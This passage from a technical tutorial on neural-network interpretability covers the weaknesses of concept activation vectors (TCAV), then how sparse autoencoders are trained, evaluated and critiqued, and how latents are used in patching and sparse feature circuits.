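Here τᵢ is the standard error of S(xᵢ), given by τᵢ² = zᵢᵀC zᵢ, where zᵢ is the gradient for that input and C is the CAV's covariance matrix. The constant κ sets how sharply the count switches from 0 to 1. Ordinary TCAV counts an input with S = 0.01 and one with S = 0.15 both as 1. With κ = 1 and τ = 0.05 for both inputs, the first instead counts as Φ(0.2) = 0.58 and the second as Φ(3) = 0.999.

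Schnoor and colleagues single out two values of κ. With κ = 1, each term is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior knowledge of the sensitivity. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same average as the score from s batches, and its variance is no larger. For a neutral concept, the variance is about a third lower.

They tested both versions on ten attributes and ten classes of birds, drawing 250 sets of examples for each setting. Ordinary TCAV was consistently the most variable method, and the version that matches the batch average was the least. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so the main benefit is a better indication of how certain a score is.

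Even with this method, the term for a truly neutral input doesn't converge to 0.5 as examples are added. S divided by its standard error has the same spread however many examples there are, so with κ = 1 the term is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Its variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for ordinary TCAV.

The dependence on random examples also gives anyone who controls them a way to manipulate the result.

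### Accurate classifiers that learn the wrong thing

The bird experiment also showed an error that smoothing can't fix. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so the average difference between birds with and without an attribute partly reflects their species. Schnoor and colleagues computed a second direction from differences within each species. For some attribute-class pairs, the share of inputs with a positive sensitivity differed considerably between the two directions.

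Researchers usually check a CAV by measuring how accurately its classifier recognises the concept, but *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) shows that this accuracy can establish little. Their procedure for a concept such as "horse" was as follows.

1. Train a classifier on the activations of 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Apply it to other images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly labels as containing one.
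3. Train a second classifier to separate these mistakes from ordinary images without horses.
4. Test both classifiers on new images, half of which contain horses.

Across 148 kinds of object in the image classifier ResNet-50, the first classifier was right 81% of the time on average. The second was right 74% of the time, although its training set contained no examples of the concept. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The two CAVs also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). For comparison, the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44.

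Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the first classifier's accuracy comes from things that often appear with the object. The similarity of 0.62 is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because step 2 selects images that score highly along the first CAV. The second classifier would partly recover that direction even if the mistakes were due to chance.

Pictures of what the CAVs respond to are more direct evidence. The images that the researchers generated to match the CAV for "car" appeared to contain vegetation and stretches of road. Both were much fainter after the researchers removed the part that this CAV shared with the CAV trained on mistakes.

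They also mapped which parts of an image the classifier relies on. An activation in a convolutional network such as ResNet-50 is a grid of H × W positions with several channels at each. If v is the CAV, z the activation and b the classifier's constant term, the contribution of one position is

φ = b/(HW) + Σ v_c z_c, summed over the channels c at that position

The contributions add up to the classifier's score before it is converted to a probability. For "building", the maps often highlighted the upper corners of the image. The researchers suspect that the classifier was using the presence of sky to determine whether the photograph was taken outdoors.

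The most direct remedy is to add comparison images that show the usual surroundings without the concept, such as empty roads for "car". If object outlines are available, one can also train the CAV to respond only inside them. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report that this generally made CAVs match their concepts more closely, as did giving each channel the same weight at every position.

Another check is to test classes for which the answer is fairly obvious. With a CAV for "dog", the TCAV scores were around 0.7 for dog breeds and close to 0.5 for most other ImageNet classes, so the CAV captured something about dogs. At several late layers, however, the dog breeds did not stand out. The researchers think the CAVs there represented the concept poorly, since concepts generally become easier to separate in later layers.

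### The classifier's direction and the concept's signal

A CAV can also point the wrong way when the examples are well chosen, as in the earlier example with stripes and brightness, where the classifier's direction and the difference of means gave opposite TCAV scores. For a concept that is either present or absent, the difference of means, μ₊ − μ₋, is the signal direction that Pahde and colleagues propose in *Navigating Neural Space*. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix C, the best linear classifier instead has the direction

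w = C⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The two directions differ because of the factor C⁻¹. Suppose that brightness in that example has variance 1 and each activation also has independent noise with variance 0.1. Then C has 1.1 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, so w is proportional to (1, −0.91), while the signal direction is still (1, 0).

In practice the two directions may be close. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a surprisingly high average similarity between them, and pictures of what they responded to were usually indistinguishable. So switching to the difference of means is unlikely to remove the roads from a CAV for "car".

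### Layers that disagree

A TCAV score describes one layer, but researchers usually want to draw a conclusion about the whole network. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, asked whether CAVs from two layers can mean the same thing. Let f be the part of the network that turns the earlier activation a₁ into the later one. They call the vectors v₁ and v₂ consistent if

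f(a₁ + v₁) = f(a₁) + v₂ for every input

so that adding v₁ at the earlier layer has the same effect as adding v₂ at the later one. They proved that, for a smooth f, this is possible only if f is a linear function plus one that repeats with period v₁. A trained network is unlikely to have this form. Even one ReLU breaks the condition, since adding 1 to its input raises the output by 1 if the input was 2 and by 0 if it was −3. No single v₂ matches both changes.

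Nicolson and colleagues took the CAV for "striped" from one layer of ResNet-50 and used gradient descent to search for a vector in a later layer that matched it. Some mismatch always remained. The ordinary CAVs from the two layers matched each other less well than the vector found by this search matched the earlier CAV, but better than CAVs trained on random images matched each other. The researchers speculate that each layer represents different aspects of a concept.

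They also built Elements, a set of artificial images of coloured and textured shapes, to control which concepts define each class. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. Classifier accuracy was above 93% at every layer, so it was no basis for preferring either answer.

To measure how often layers disagree, Nicolson and colleagues took the share p of layers where the TCAV score was above the average for random CAVs, and computed |2p − 1|. The result is 1 when all layers agree and 0 when they are evenly split. If 8 of 10 layers are above the average, it is 0.6. The mean was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. Even splits were rare (5.5% and 2.1% of cases), but in 23% and 14% of cases the result was 0.5 or lower, so at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with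 the rest. They recommend testing several layers.

*GCAV* proposes a single concept vector for the whole network instead of one per layer. It compresses the CAVs from all layers to the same length, trains a model to bring CAVs for the same concept closer together, and merges them. Decoders then convert the merged vector back into one vector per layer for an ordinary TCAV test. The paper reports that scores vary less across layers and that irrelevant concepts, such as "dotted" for zebras, which had scored high at some layers, no longer do.

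The last training stage adjusts the merged vector to minimise the variance of the TCAV scores across layers, and gives this three times as much weight as staying close to the original CAVs. The lower variation is therefore not evidence that the new scores are more accurate. Vectors that scored 1 at every layer would have no variance, whether or not the concept mattered. If a network responds to stripes at one layer and not at another, forcing the scores to agree would hide a real difference. A better test would use networks such as those trained on Elements, where researchers know which concepts define the classes.

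### Entangled concepts

A CAV labelled "red" may also represent other concepts. Nicolson and colleagues call it entangled with "triangle" if its dot product with the activations is always larger for images with triangles than for images without them. They look for entanglement by measuring the cosine similarity between CAVs.

In one experiment, networks were trained on versions of the Elements dataset that differed only in how closely red was associated with triangles. When all combinations of colour and shape were equally likely, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When triangles were the only red shapes, the two CAVs were slightly similar. When red and triangles always occurred together, they were almost as similar to each other as CAVs for the same concept were. CAVs for different colours often had a negative similarity, so the CAV for "red" also represented "not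 blue" and "not green".

They then tested the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores at several layers. In the second, where only triangles could be red, "red" also had high scores. This network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably didn't use colour and that the high score for "red" was misleading.

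Perfect accuracy doesn't rule out a real effect, though. Red was a reliable sign of a triangle in that network's training data, so the network could have used red as extra evidence without making mistakes. Changing a striped triangle from red to blue and measuring the change in the class logit would test this.

Their medical example shows that a plausible pattern of scores can come from unsuitable CAVs. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma and tested clinical concepts that experts had labelled, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. When the comparison images were random, the CAV classifiers for these concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate. When the comparison images were ones in which experts had marked the feature as absent, accuracy was 60% to 75%. Many of the TCAV scores were still consistent across layers, and irregular features had high scores for malignant lesions,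 as a doctor would expect.

But when the comparison images were those without the feature, the CAVs for opposite concepts were often the most similar. The CAV for "regular vascular structures" was positively similar only to the one for "irregular vascular structures". Nicolson and colleagues suspect this was because the two CAVs shared comparison images, so both may largely have represented the presence of vascular structures. The researchers decided that neither set of clinical CAVs could produce meaningful scores. Contrasting regular directly with irregular structures would isolate regularity better.

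### Position in the image

If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left". In a convolutional network, one can check this by reshaping the CAV to match the activation grid and computing the length of the vector at each position. Positions where the length is close to zero contribute almost nothing to the TCAV score.

In the melanoma network, Nicolson and colleagues found that the CAV for "dark borders" was strongest at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example images improved the classifier's accuracy, but the CAV remained uneven. It is best to inspect individual CAVs as well as their average, because differences in position can cancel out across runs. This check doesn't apply to transformers, where there is only preliminary evidence that CAVs depend on position.

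A CAV's dependence on position can also be useful. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, while the scores of CAVs for the right often did not differ significantly from random. Researchers can therefore train a separate CAV for each position to test whether a network responds to a concept the same way wherever it appears.

### Small steps and large interventions

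Even when a CAV represents the right concept, the sensitivity computed from it is only the slope of the class logit at the current activation. Adding or removing the whole concept takes a finite step, and the slope can change along the way. Suppose the zebra logit is 3u − u², where u is the strength of the stripes along the CAV. At u = 1, the logit is 2 and its slope is 1, so the sensitivity is positive. Increasing u to 3 lowers the logit to 0, whereas a constant slope would have raised it to 4.

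Saturation causes the opposite error. In the toy network's clean state, for example, small steps have no effect but a large one does. To find out what happens when the concept disappears, researchers should therefore change the input or take finite steps along the CAV. Steps of several sizes show where the effect levels off or reverses, and steps of the same length in random directions show how much of the effect any disturbance would cause.

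### Concepts without a single direction

TCAV can also miss a concept that the network uses. Suppose a layer has two activations, u and v, each either 1 or −1, and the concept is present when they are equal. The examples with the concept are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those without it are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have an average of (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, and no straight line separates them. The next layer can still detect the concept by computing

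ReLU(u + v) + ReLU(−u − v)

which is 2 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. A linear classifier would fail at the first layer but succeed on this new value.

Classifier accuracy may therefore be low because the network has not learned the concept, because it represents the concept in a non-linear way, or because the examples are poor. Testing other layers can help, as can concept activation regions, a method that uses a classifier with a curved boundary. However, Wenkmann and Garreau found that this method's running time grows with the square of the number of random examples.

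A null TCAV result can be inconclusive even when the concept classifier is highly accurate. The concept may form a curved set in activation space, so the direction that strengthens it differs between inputs. It may also raise the class logit for half of the inputs and lower it for the others, which gives a TCAV score of 0.5 even if both effects are large. Plotting the individual sensitivities would reveal this split.

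### A checklist for TCAV claims

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples. If it is close to chance, reject any claim about the concept's influence, including a claim that it has none.
2. Test the CAV on images with the usual surroundings but without the concept. If they score about as high as images with the concept, reject the CAV.
3. Compute the score with both a classifier and the difference of means. If the results point in opposite directions, withhold judgement until the cause is clear.
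4. Repeat the test with new random examples and report the spread. Reject the claim if the scores don't differ from those of separately trained random CAVs.
5. Test several layers. If they disagree, accept the claim only for the layers that support it.
6. Compare the CAV with those of related and opposite concepts. If two are very similar, don't credit the effect to one of them without changing the concepts separately.
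7. For images, check whether the CAV favours certain positions. If it does, limit the claim to those positions or retrain it on more varied examples.
8. Include classes for which the concept should and shouldn't matter. If the scores don't distinguish them, reject the CAV or find out why.
9. If the claim is about adding or removing the concept, require a test that does so. A TCAV score alone is not enough.

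## Training and reading a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of directions from a network's activations without labelled examples, and researchers then work out what each direction represents. TCAV, by contrast, can test only concepts that somebody has thought of and collected examples for.

### Superposition

Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts polysemantic. The superposition hypothesis, which offers an explanation for such neurons, treats an activation x with n numbers as a sum:

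x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_m f_m

Each f is the direction of one concept, each a is the strength of that concept in the current input, and m is much larger than n. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any one input, because a sentence involves only a few of the concepts that a model represents.

Two neurons can represent three concepts in this way. Suppose legal language has the direction (1, 0), DNA sequences have (−0.5, 0.87) and Arabic text has (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The first neuron's value changes with all three concepts, so it doesn't reliably identify any of them. Taking the dot product of the activation with each direction separates the concepts better. When only legal language is present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the two negative values to zero.

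If legal language and a DNA sequence occur together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and its dot product with each concept's direction is only 0.5. Superposition therefore works well only when few concepts are active at once. Interference shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02 (1/√2304 in magnitude).

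### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE tries to recover the directions and strengths from the activations. Its encoder computes the latents z, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

z = σ(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one latent. The function σ, often a ReLU, keeps the latents from going negative and sets many of them to zero. Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors to minimise a loss with two parts:

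loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z_j|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total activation of the latents, and λ sets its weight.

An SAE with three latents could learn the three directions above, use the same directions in its encoder and have zero biases. For x = (2.1, 0.3), the encoder's sums are 2.1, −0.79 and −1.31. The ReLU leaves z = (2.1, 0, 0), so x̂ = (2.1, 0). The squared error is 0.3² = 0.09, which is 2% of the squared length of x. For the activation with both legal language and DNA, z = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and x̂ = (0.25, 0.43), and the squared error is 25% of the activation's squared length.

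The L1 penalty also weakens the latents that should be active, as *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes. With λ = 0.4, the loss for x = (2.1, 0.3) is lowest when the first latent is 1.9, although 2.1 would give a smaller reconstruction error. An SAE could also reduce the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking its latents and lengthening its decoder directions to match, so developers fix the length of each direction at 1.

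Newer designs limit the number of active latents more directly. If the encoder's sums for four latents are 3.0, 0.8, 0.1 and −0.5, the main options give:

| Design | Rule | Resulting latents |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | Keep every positive sum | 3.0, 0.8, 0.1, 0 |
| TopK with k = 1 | Keep only the k largest sums | 3.0, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with threshold 0.5 | Keep sums above a threshold learned for each latent | 3.0, 0.8, 0, 0 |

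TopK needs no sparsity penalty, but it allows the same number of latents for every token, however much the token's activation contains. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU also lets the number vary. Its loss penalises the number of active latents instead of their strength. Reaching a particular number takes repeated training runs with different settings.

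### From activations to labelled latents

In 2023, two groups, Cunningham and colleagues and a team at Anthropic (*Towards Monosemanticity*), trained SAEs on small language models and found latents for features such as Arabic text, DNA sequences and legal terms. In 2024, Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model mention the bridge in most answers.

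The procedure has since become fairly standard. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, carried it out as follows.

1. Choose a layer. They mainly used the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers.
2. Run the model on ordinary text and collect the activations. They used 500 million tokens of web text.
3. Choose the number of latents and the sparsity. They used 73,728 latents, 32 for each dimension of the activation, with 80 to 320 active at a time.
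4. Train the SAE. Each one took about 12 hours on a single A100 graphics processor.
5. Set aside "dead" latents, which almost never activate. Here these were about 0.1% of the total.
6. For each latent under study, gather the passages that activate it most strongly. They took up to 15.
7. Give these passages to a language model and ask for a short description. They used GPT-4o-mini.
8. Test the description on 50 passages that activate the latent at various strengths and 50 random ones that do not. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini reads only the description and predicts which passages activate the latent.

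The label's score is the share of correct predictions. Half of the test passages activate the latent, so guessing would score 0.5, and a high score can overstate how well the label fits ordinary text. Suppose the predictions are correct for 90% of passages that activate the latent and 90% of those that don't, and the latent activates in one ordinary passage out of 1,000. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, there would be 90 correct predictions that the latent activates and 9,990 false ones.

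The quality of a latent's label also depends on what the labelling model is shown. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, labelled latents from a model that answers questions about images. An earlier method showed the labelling model only the image patches that activated a latent and blacked out the rest. With that method, 15% of visual labels matched their own images better than any other label did. When Lanza and colleagues added each image's question and answer, the share rose to 45%. Part of that gain may come from having fewer competing labels, since their method proposed 470 visual labels and the earlier one 1,391.

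Researchers can sometimes use published SAEs instead of training their own. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is an open collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and the Prisma toolkit includes SAEs for the image model CLIP. The Neuronpedia website covers many public SAEs, showing the examples that activate each latent most strongly and the tokens that the latent makes more or less likely.

### The part that the latents miss

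The reconstruction is never exact. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, including these four:

| Latents | Active on average | Squared error | Recovered performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The last column shows how well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation, on a scale where the original scores 100% and all zeros scores 0%. The percentages look high partly because replacing the activation with zeros harms the predictions so much. The error itself falls slowly, and the last step in the table uses eight times as many latents but removes only 22% of the remaining error.

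Some of a small SAE's error comes from concepts it has no latent for. The SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but the SAE with 768 had nothing similar. On text that activated this latent, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose from 2.23 to 2.52. Using a similarity threshold, Leask and colleagues found that 657 of the larger SAE's latents had no counterpart in the smaller one.

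An explanation that uses only latents leaves out whatever the reconstruction error contains. Researchers who test latents inside a model therefore often add the error back to the reconstruction, so that inserting the autoencoder doesn't by itself change the model's output.

### Splitting and absorption

An SAE with more latents often splits a broad concept into narrower ones. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate latents for tokens that start with a capital "L" and a small "l". This splitting is fairly harmless because the parts are easy to recognise and researchers can add them together.

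The sparsity penalty also favours merging features that occur together. In the toy network, suppose h1 and h2 are always both 1 or both 0 in the training data. Separate latents for h1 and h2 would rebuild (1, 1) with a strength of 1 each, for an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds it equally well with a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of only 1.41. Training would favour the single latent, which hides that either activation alone is enough to produce the output.

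Absorption happens when one concept always implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with "s". An SAE could represent this with two active latents, one for the word and one for its first letter, but building the first-letter direction into the "short" latent and switching the other off for that word reduces the sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one could occur only together with another, the latent for the general concept stopped activating whenever the specific one was present.

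They found the same pattern in a Gemma Scope SAE. Latent 6510 responded to most tokens starting with "s" but not to "short", which activated latent 1085 instead. Latent 1085 was only about a fifth as aligned with the first-letter direction as latent 6510, but its activation on "short" was about five times latent 6510's usual activation. Removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, and that effect vanished once the researchers removed the latent's component along the first-letter direction.

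To find such cases, they searched hundreds of SAEs for tokens that a linear probe classified correctly but the first-letter latents missed, and where one other latent clearly supplied the letter. Every SAE they tested showed absorption, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because it ignores cases where several latents together supply the letter.

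Researchers can't detect absorption by looking only at a latent's strongest examples, because those examples never include inputs that contain the concept but don't activate the latent. Anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector should also collect inputs that contain the concept and count how many activate it.

### No canonical set of latents

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, which they define as unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Small SAEs are incomplete because they miss some latents. Large SAEs represent combinations, which can be broken down further. For example, with three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six latents and use two of them, "blue" and "square", for a blue square. A larger one can learn a latent for each of the nine combinations and use only one at a time, which is sparser but adds no information.

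"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether real latents are combinations of simpler parts by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital "E". Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

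This is good evidence that many latents share components. It doesn't show that latents consist entirely of shared components, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. The matching test was also somewhat easy, because the four wrong answers were random latents and the description of each component drew on all the latents that contained it, including the right answer.

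Latents also vary between training runs, as Paulo and Belrose found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). This is partly to be expected, because sparse decomposition doesn't generally guarantee a single best answer. A researcher who relies on a particular latent can retrain the SAE from a different random start and check whether a similar latent appears. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several SAE sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

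### Comparisons with random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an SAE with good scores has found the right directions. They began with artificial activations of 100 numbers. Each activation was a sum of about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200, and the SAEs were given the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as in real data, all four designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance. However, TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

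When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The task was therefore solvable, but an SAE could reconstruct its input fairly well without solving it. The setting is more crowded than a real model, since about 20 directions were active in 100 dimensions, whereas the SAEs for Gemma used at most 320 latents in 2,304 dimensions.

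For real activations nobody knows the true directions, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values. These are the results for a BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 160 active latents:

| Version | Explained variance | Detecting a concept with one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
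| Decoder directions kept close to their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing score measures, for example, whether swapping latents can make a model place Paris in Japan without also changing the language it says Parisians speak. Label scores were also similar, averaging 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the version kept close to its random start.

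The conclusion in the paper's abstract that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" is too strong. It compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Across the models and layers tested, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 of concept detection and 20 of 30 of editing.

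The strongest baseline can also learn a lot during training. Its decoder directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, such a direction can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a concept's true direction, far above the 0.02 typical of random directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that it has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given concept's direction, but a partial match may be enough to score well. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the explained variance to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68.

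The results for fully fixed directions are harder to dismiss. With 73,728 random directions, almost any concept will correlate with some latent, so a detection score of 0.69 doesn't show that training found anything. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, and that their work is "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They suggest requiring new designs to clearly beat these baselines. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also found that two measures in SAEBench, the most widely used test suite, are too unreliable to use.

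A related control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. The SAE latents got label scores similar to those from trained transformers. The later conference version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits this claim to "many settings".

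Even a transformer with random weights gives different activations for different words, so an SAE can find latents for words without the model having learned anything. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, the interpretability researchers Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, among others, accepted the results but attributed them partly to the labelling procedure. If so, the results are more of a problem for label scores than for SAEs. A good label shows that a latent tracks something in the text, but not that the model learned to compute it.

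### Concepts that form curves

SAEs are built on the assumption that each concept has its own direction, but some concepts vary continuously. The activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a loop, with neighbouring days close together. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call such shapes manifolds and report similar ones for years, temperatures and colours in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved activations smoothly from one day to the next, the model's predictions changed smoothly too, so the shape affects what the model does.

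An SAE can represent a loop with a small group of latents that are active for every day and vary in strength around the loop, or with latents that each respond to one stretch of it. If eight directions are spaced 45 degrees apart around a circle and one latent is active at a time, every point is within 22.5 degrees of a direction, and the squared error is at most 15% of the point's squared length.

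Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 and found a mixture of the two. Each concept was spread over many more latents than its shape required, and the latents' roles partly overlapped. For the concept of years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they were active for every tenth year, while others tracked the decade. No single latent would reveal that the model arranges years along a curve.

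Rotating all eight directions in the circle example by 10 degrees gives eight different latents with the same average error. Bhalla and colleagues argue that disagreement between SAE training runs may likewise reflect equally good tilings of the same shape. This is only a partial defence of SAEs, because it applies only to concepts that form such shapes and so can't explain every disagreement.

The paper suggests interpreting latents in groups. The researchers grouped latents that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed an unexpected one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions worked poorly. The researchers regard even their own method as a workaround, because latents with mixed roles blur the groups.

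### Latents that disappear in a paraphrase

A latent that represents a meaning should stay active when somebody rewords the text. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) tested this for TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2. It measured sensitivity, the probability that a latent active on a text is also active on a paraphrase. For rare latents, those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, sensitivity was 0.650 in an SAE with 3,072 latents and k = 32, and 0.585 in one with 12,288 latents and k = 128. For latents active on at least half of the inputs, it stayed above 0.95.

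To separate the two changes, they trained SAEs with every combination of three sizes and three values of k. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare latents by 14.8 percentage points on average, while changing the number of latents shifted it by less than 2 points. But the higher k improved the reconstruction.

The cause appears to be that latents near the cutoff have almost equal encoder sums. TopK ranks the latents by these sums and drops those below rank k. With k = 128, the sums at ranks 128 and 129 were almost equal for 54% of the texts, compared with 10% for k = 32. One rare latent fell from rank 128 for the original sentence to 155 for a paraphrase. TopK dropped 94% of the latents closest to the cutoff in the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

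Huang and colleagues then added a term to the loss that keeps a text's active latents ranked above their closest competitors in its paraphrase. On texts they had not used to develop the method, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555 and barely affected reconstruction. Sensitivity rose by only 1.7 points on a Qwen model and fell by 0.8 points on Gemma-2-9B.

Some of the losses may be legitimate, because a latent for one word should switch off when a paraphrase drops that word. The test also used one averaged activation for each text, but the SAEs had learned to reconstruct single-token activations. The results may therefore not reflect how stable the latents are in ordinary use.

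Together with Chanin and colleagues' results, the study suggests a trade-off in choosing sparsity. Allowing fewer active latents increases absorption, while allowing more can make rare latents less stable. The findings come from different models and mostly different SAE designs, so it is worth measuring both problems on the SAE being used.

### Using SAEs to find unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) reply to the critics in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* by distinguishing two kinds of task. Simpler methods have often beaten SAEs at detecting or strengthening a concept that the researcher has already named, but the paper argues that SAEs are most useful when the researcher doesn't yet know which concept to look for. For example, an SAE trained on news headlines can produce hundreds of candidate concepts, and a researcher can then check which ones predict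 how many people click.

When an SAE is used to suggest hypotheses about data, it matters less that another SAE would have produced a different list. If an SAE suggests that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks, researchers can test the idea on new headlines without referring to the latent. They can't test a claim about what a language model represents internally this way, and must instead intervene on the latent inside the model.

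## Applying patching, gradients and concept vectors to latents

To intervene on a latent, a researcher changes its strength, adds the difference to the activation and lets the rest of the network run. If the latent has direction v and its strength goes from z to z′, the new activation is

x_patched = x + (z′ − z) v

Setting z′ to 0 ablates the latent, and taking z′ from another prompt patches it. Both leave the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct.

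In the toy network, y = min(1, h1 + h2), an SAE might learn a single latent with direction (1, 1)/√2. In the clean state, (1, 1), this latent has a strength of √2. Removing it leaves (0, 0) and lowers the output from 1 to 0, whereas removing h1 or h2 alone has no effect.

The gradient with respect to a latent's strength is

∂y/∂z = ∇y · v

This is the directional derivative that TCAV uses, with the latent's direction in place of a CAV. It is zero in the clean state because the output is saturated, so attribution patching would estimate the latent's effect as 0. Integrated gradients would give the correct effect. As the latent's strength rises from 0 to √2, the slope is √2 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is √2/2 and the attribution is √2 × √2/2 = 1.

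### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used these operations to find circuits made of latents instead of heads or neurons. They started with Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and added Gemma-2-2B in the 2025 conference version. Their main test was subject–verb agreement, where a model should follow "The teacher" with "is" and "The teachers" with "are". The method works like this:

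1. Write each attention output, MLP output and residual stream activation as a sum of its active latents, a constant and an error term, which is whatever the SAE missed. The sum equals the original activation, so the model's output doesn't change, but each latent and each error term is now a separate node.
2. Choose prompt pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and an output measure, such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is".
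3. Estimate the effect of patching each node with integrated gradients, using 10 points between the node's values on the two prompts. One run can serve many nodes, as long as none of them affects another.
4. Average the estimates over the prompt pairs and discard nodes whose average is below a threshold. Do the same for the connections between nodes.
5. On new prompt pairs, set every node outside the circuit to its average value and see how much of the behaviour survives.

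The error nodes cover the 1% to 15% of activation variance that the Pythia-70M SAEs did not capture. Marks and colleagues chose integrated gradients because attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream.

Gradient estimates can also miss connections between latents. If a latent is off in the clean run, its ReLU has a slope of zero, so the gradient through it is zero even if an upstream patch would switch it on. Zhang and Wang name the encoder's nonlinearity as an extra source of error in gradient estimates, but they did not measure how large that error is.

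For step 5, the score is

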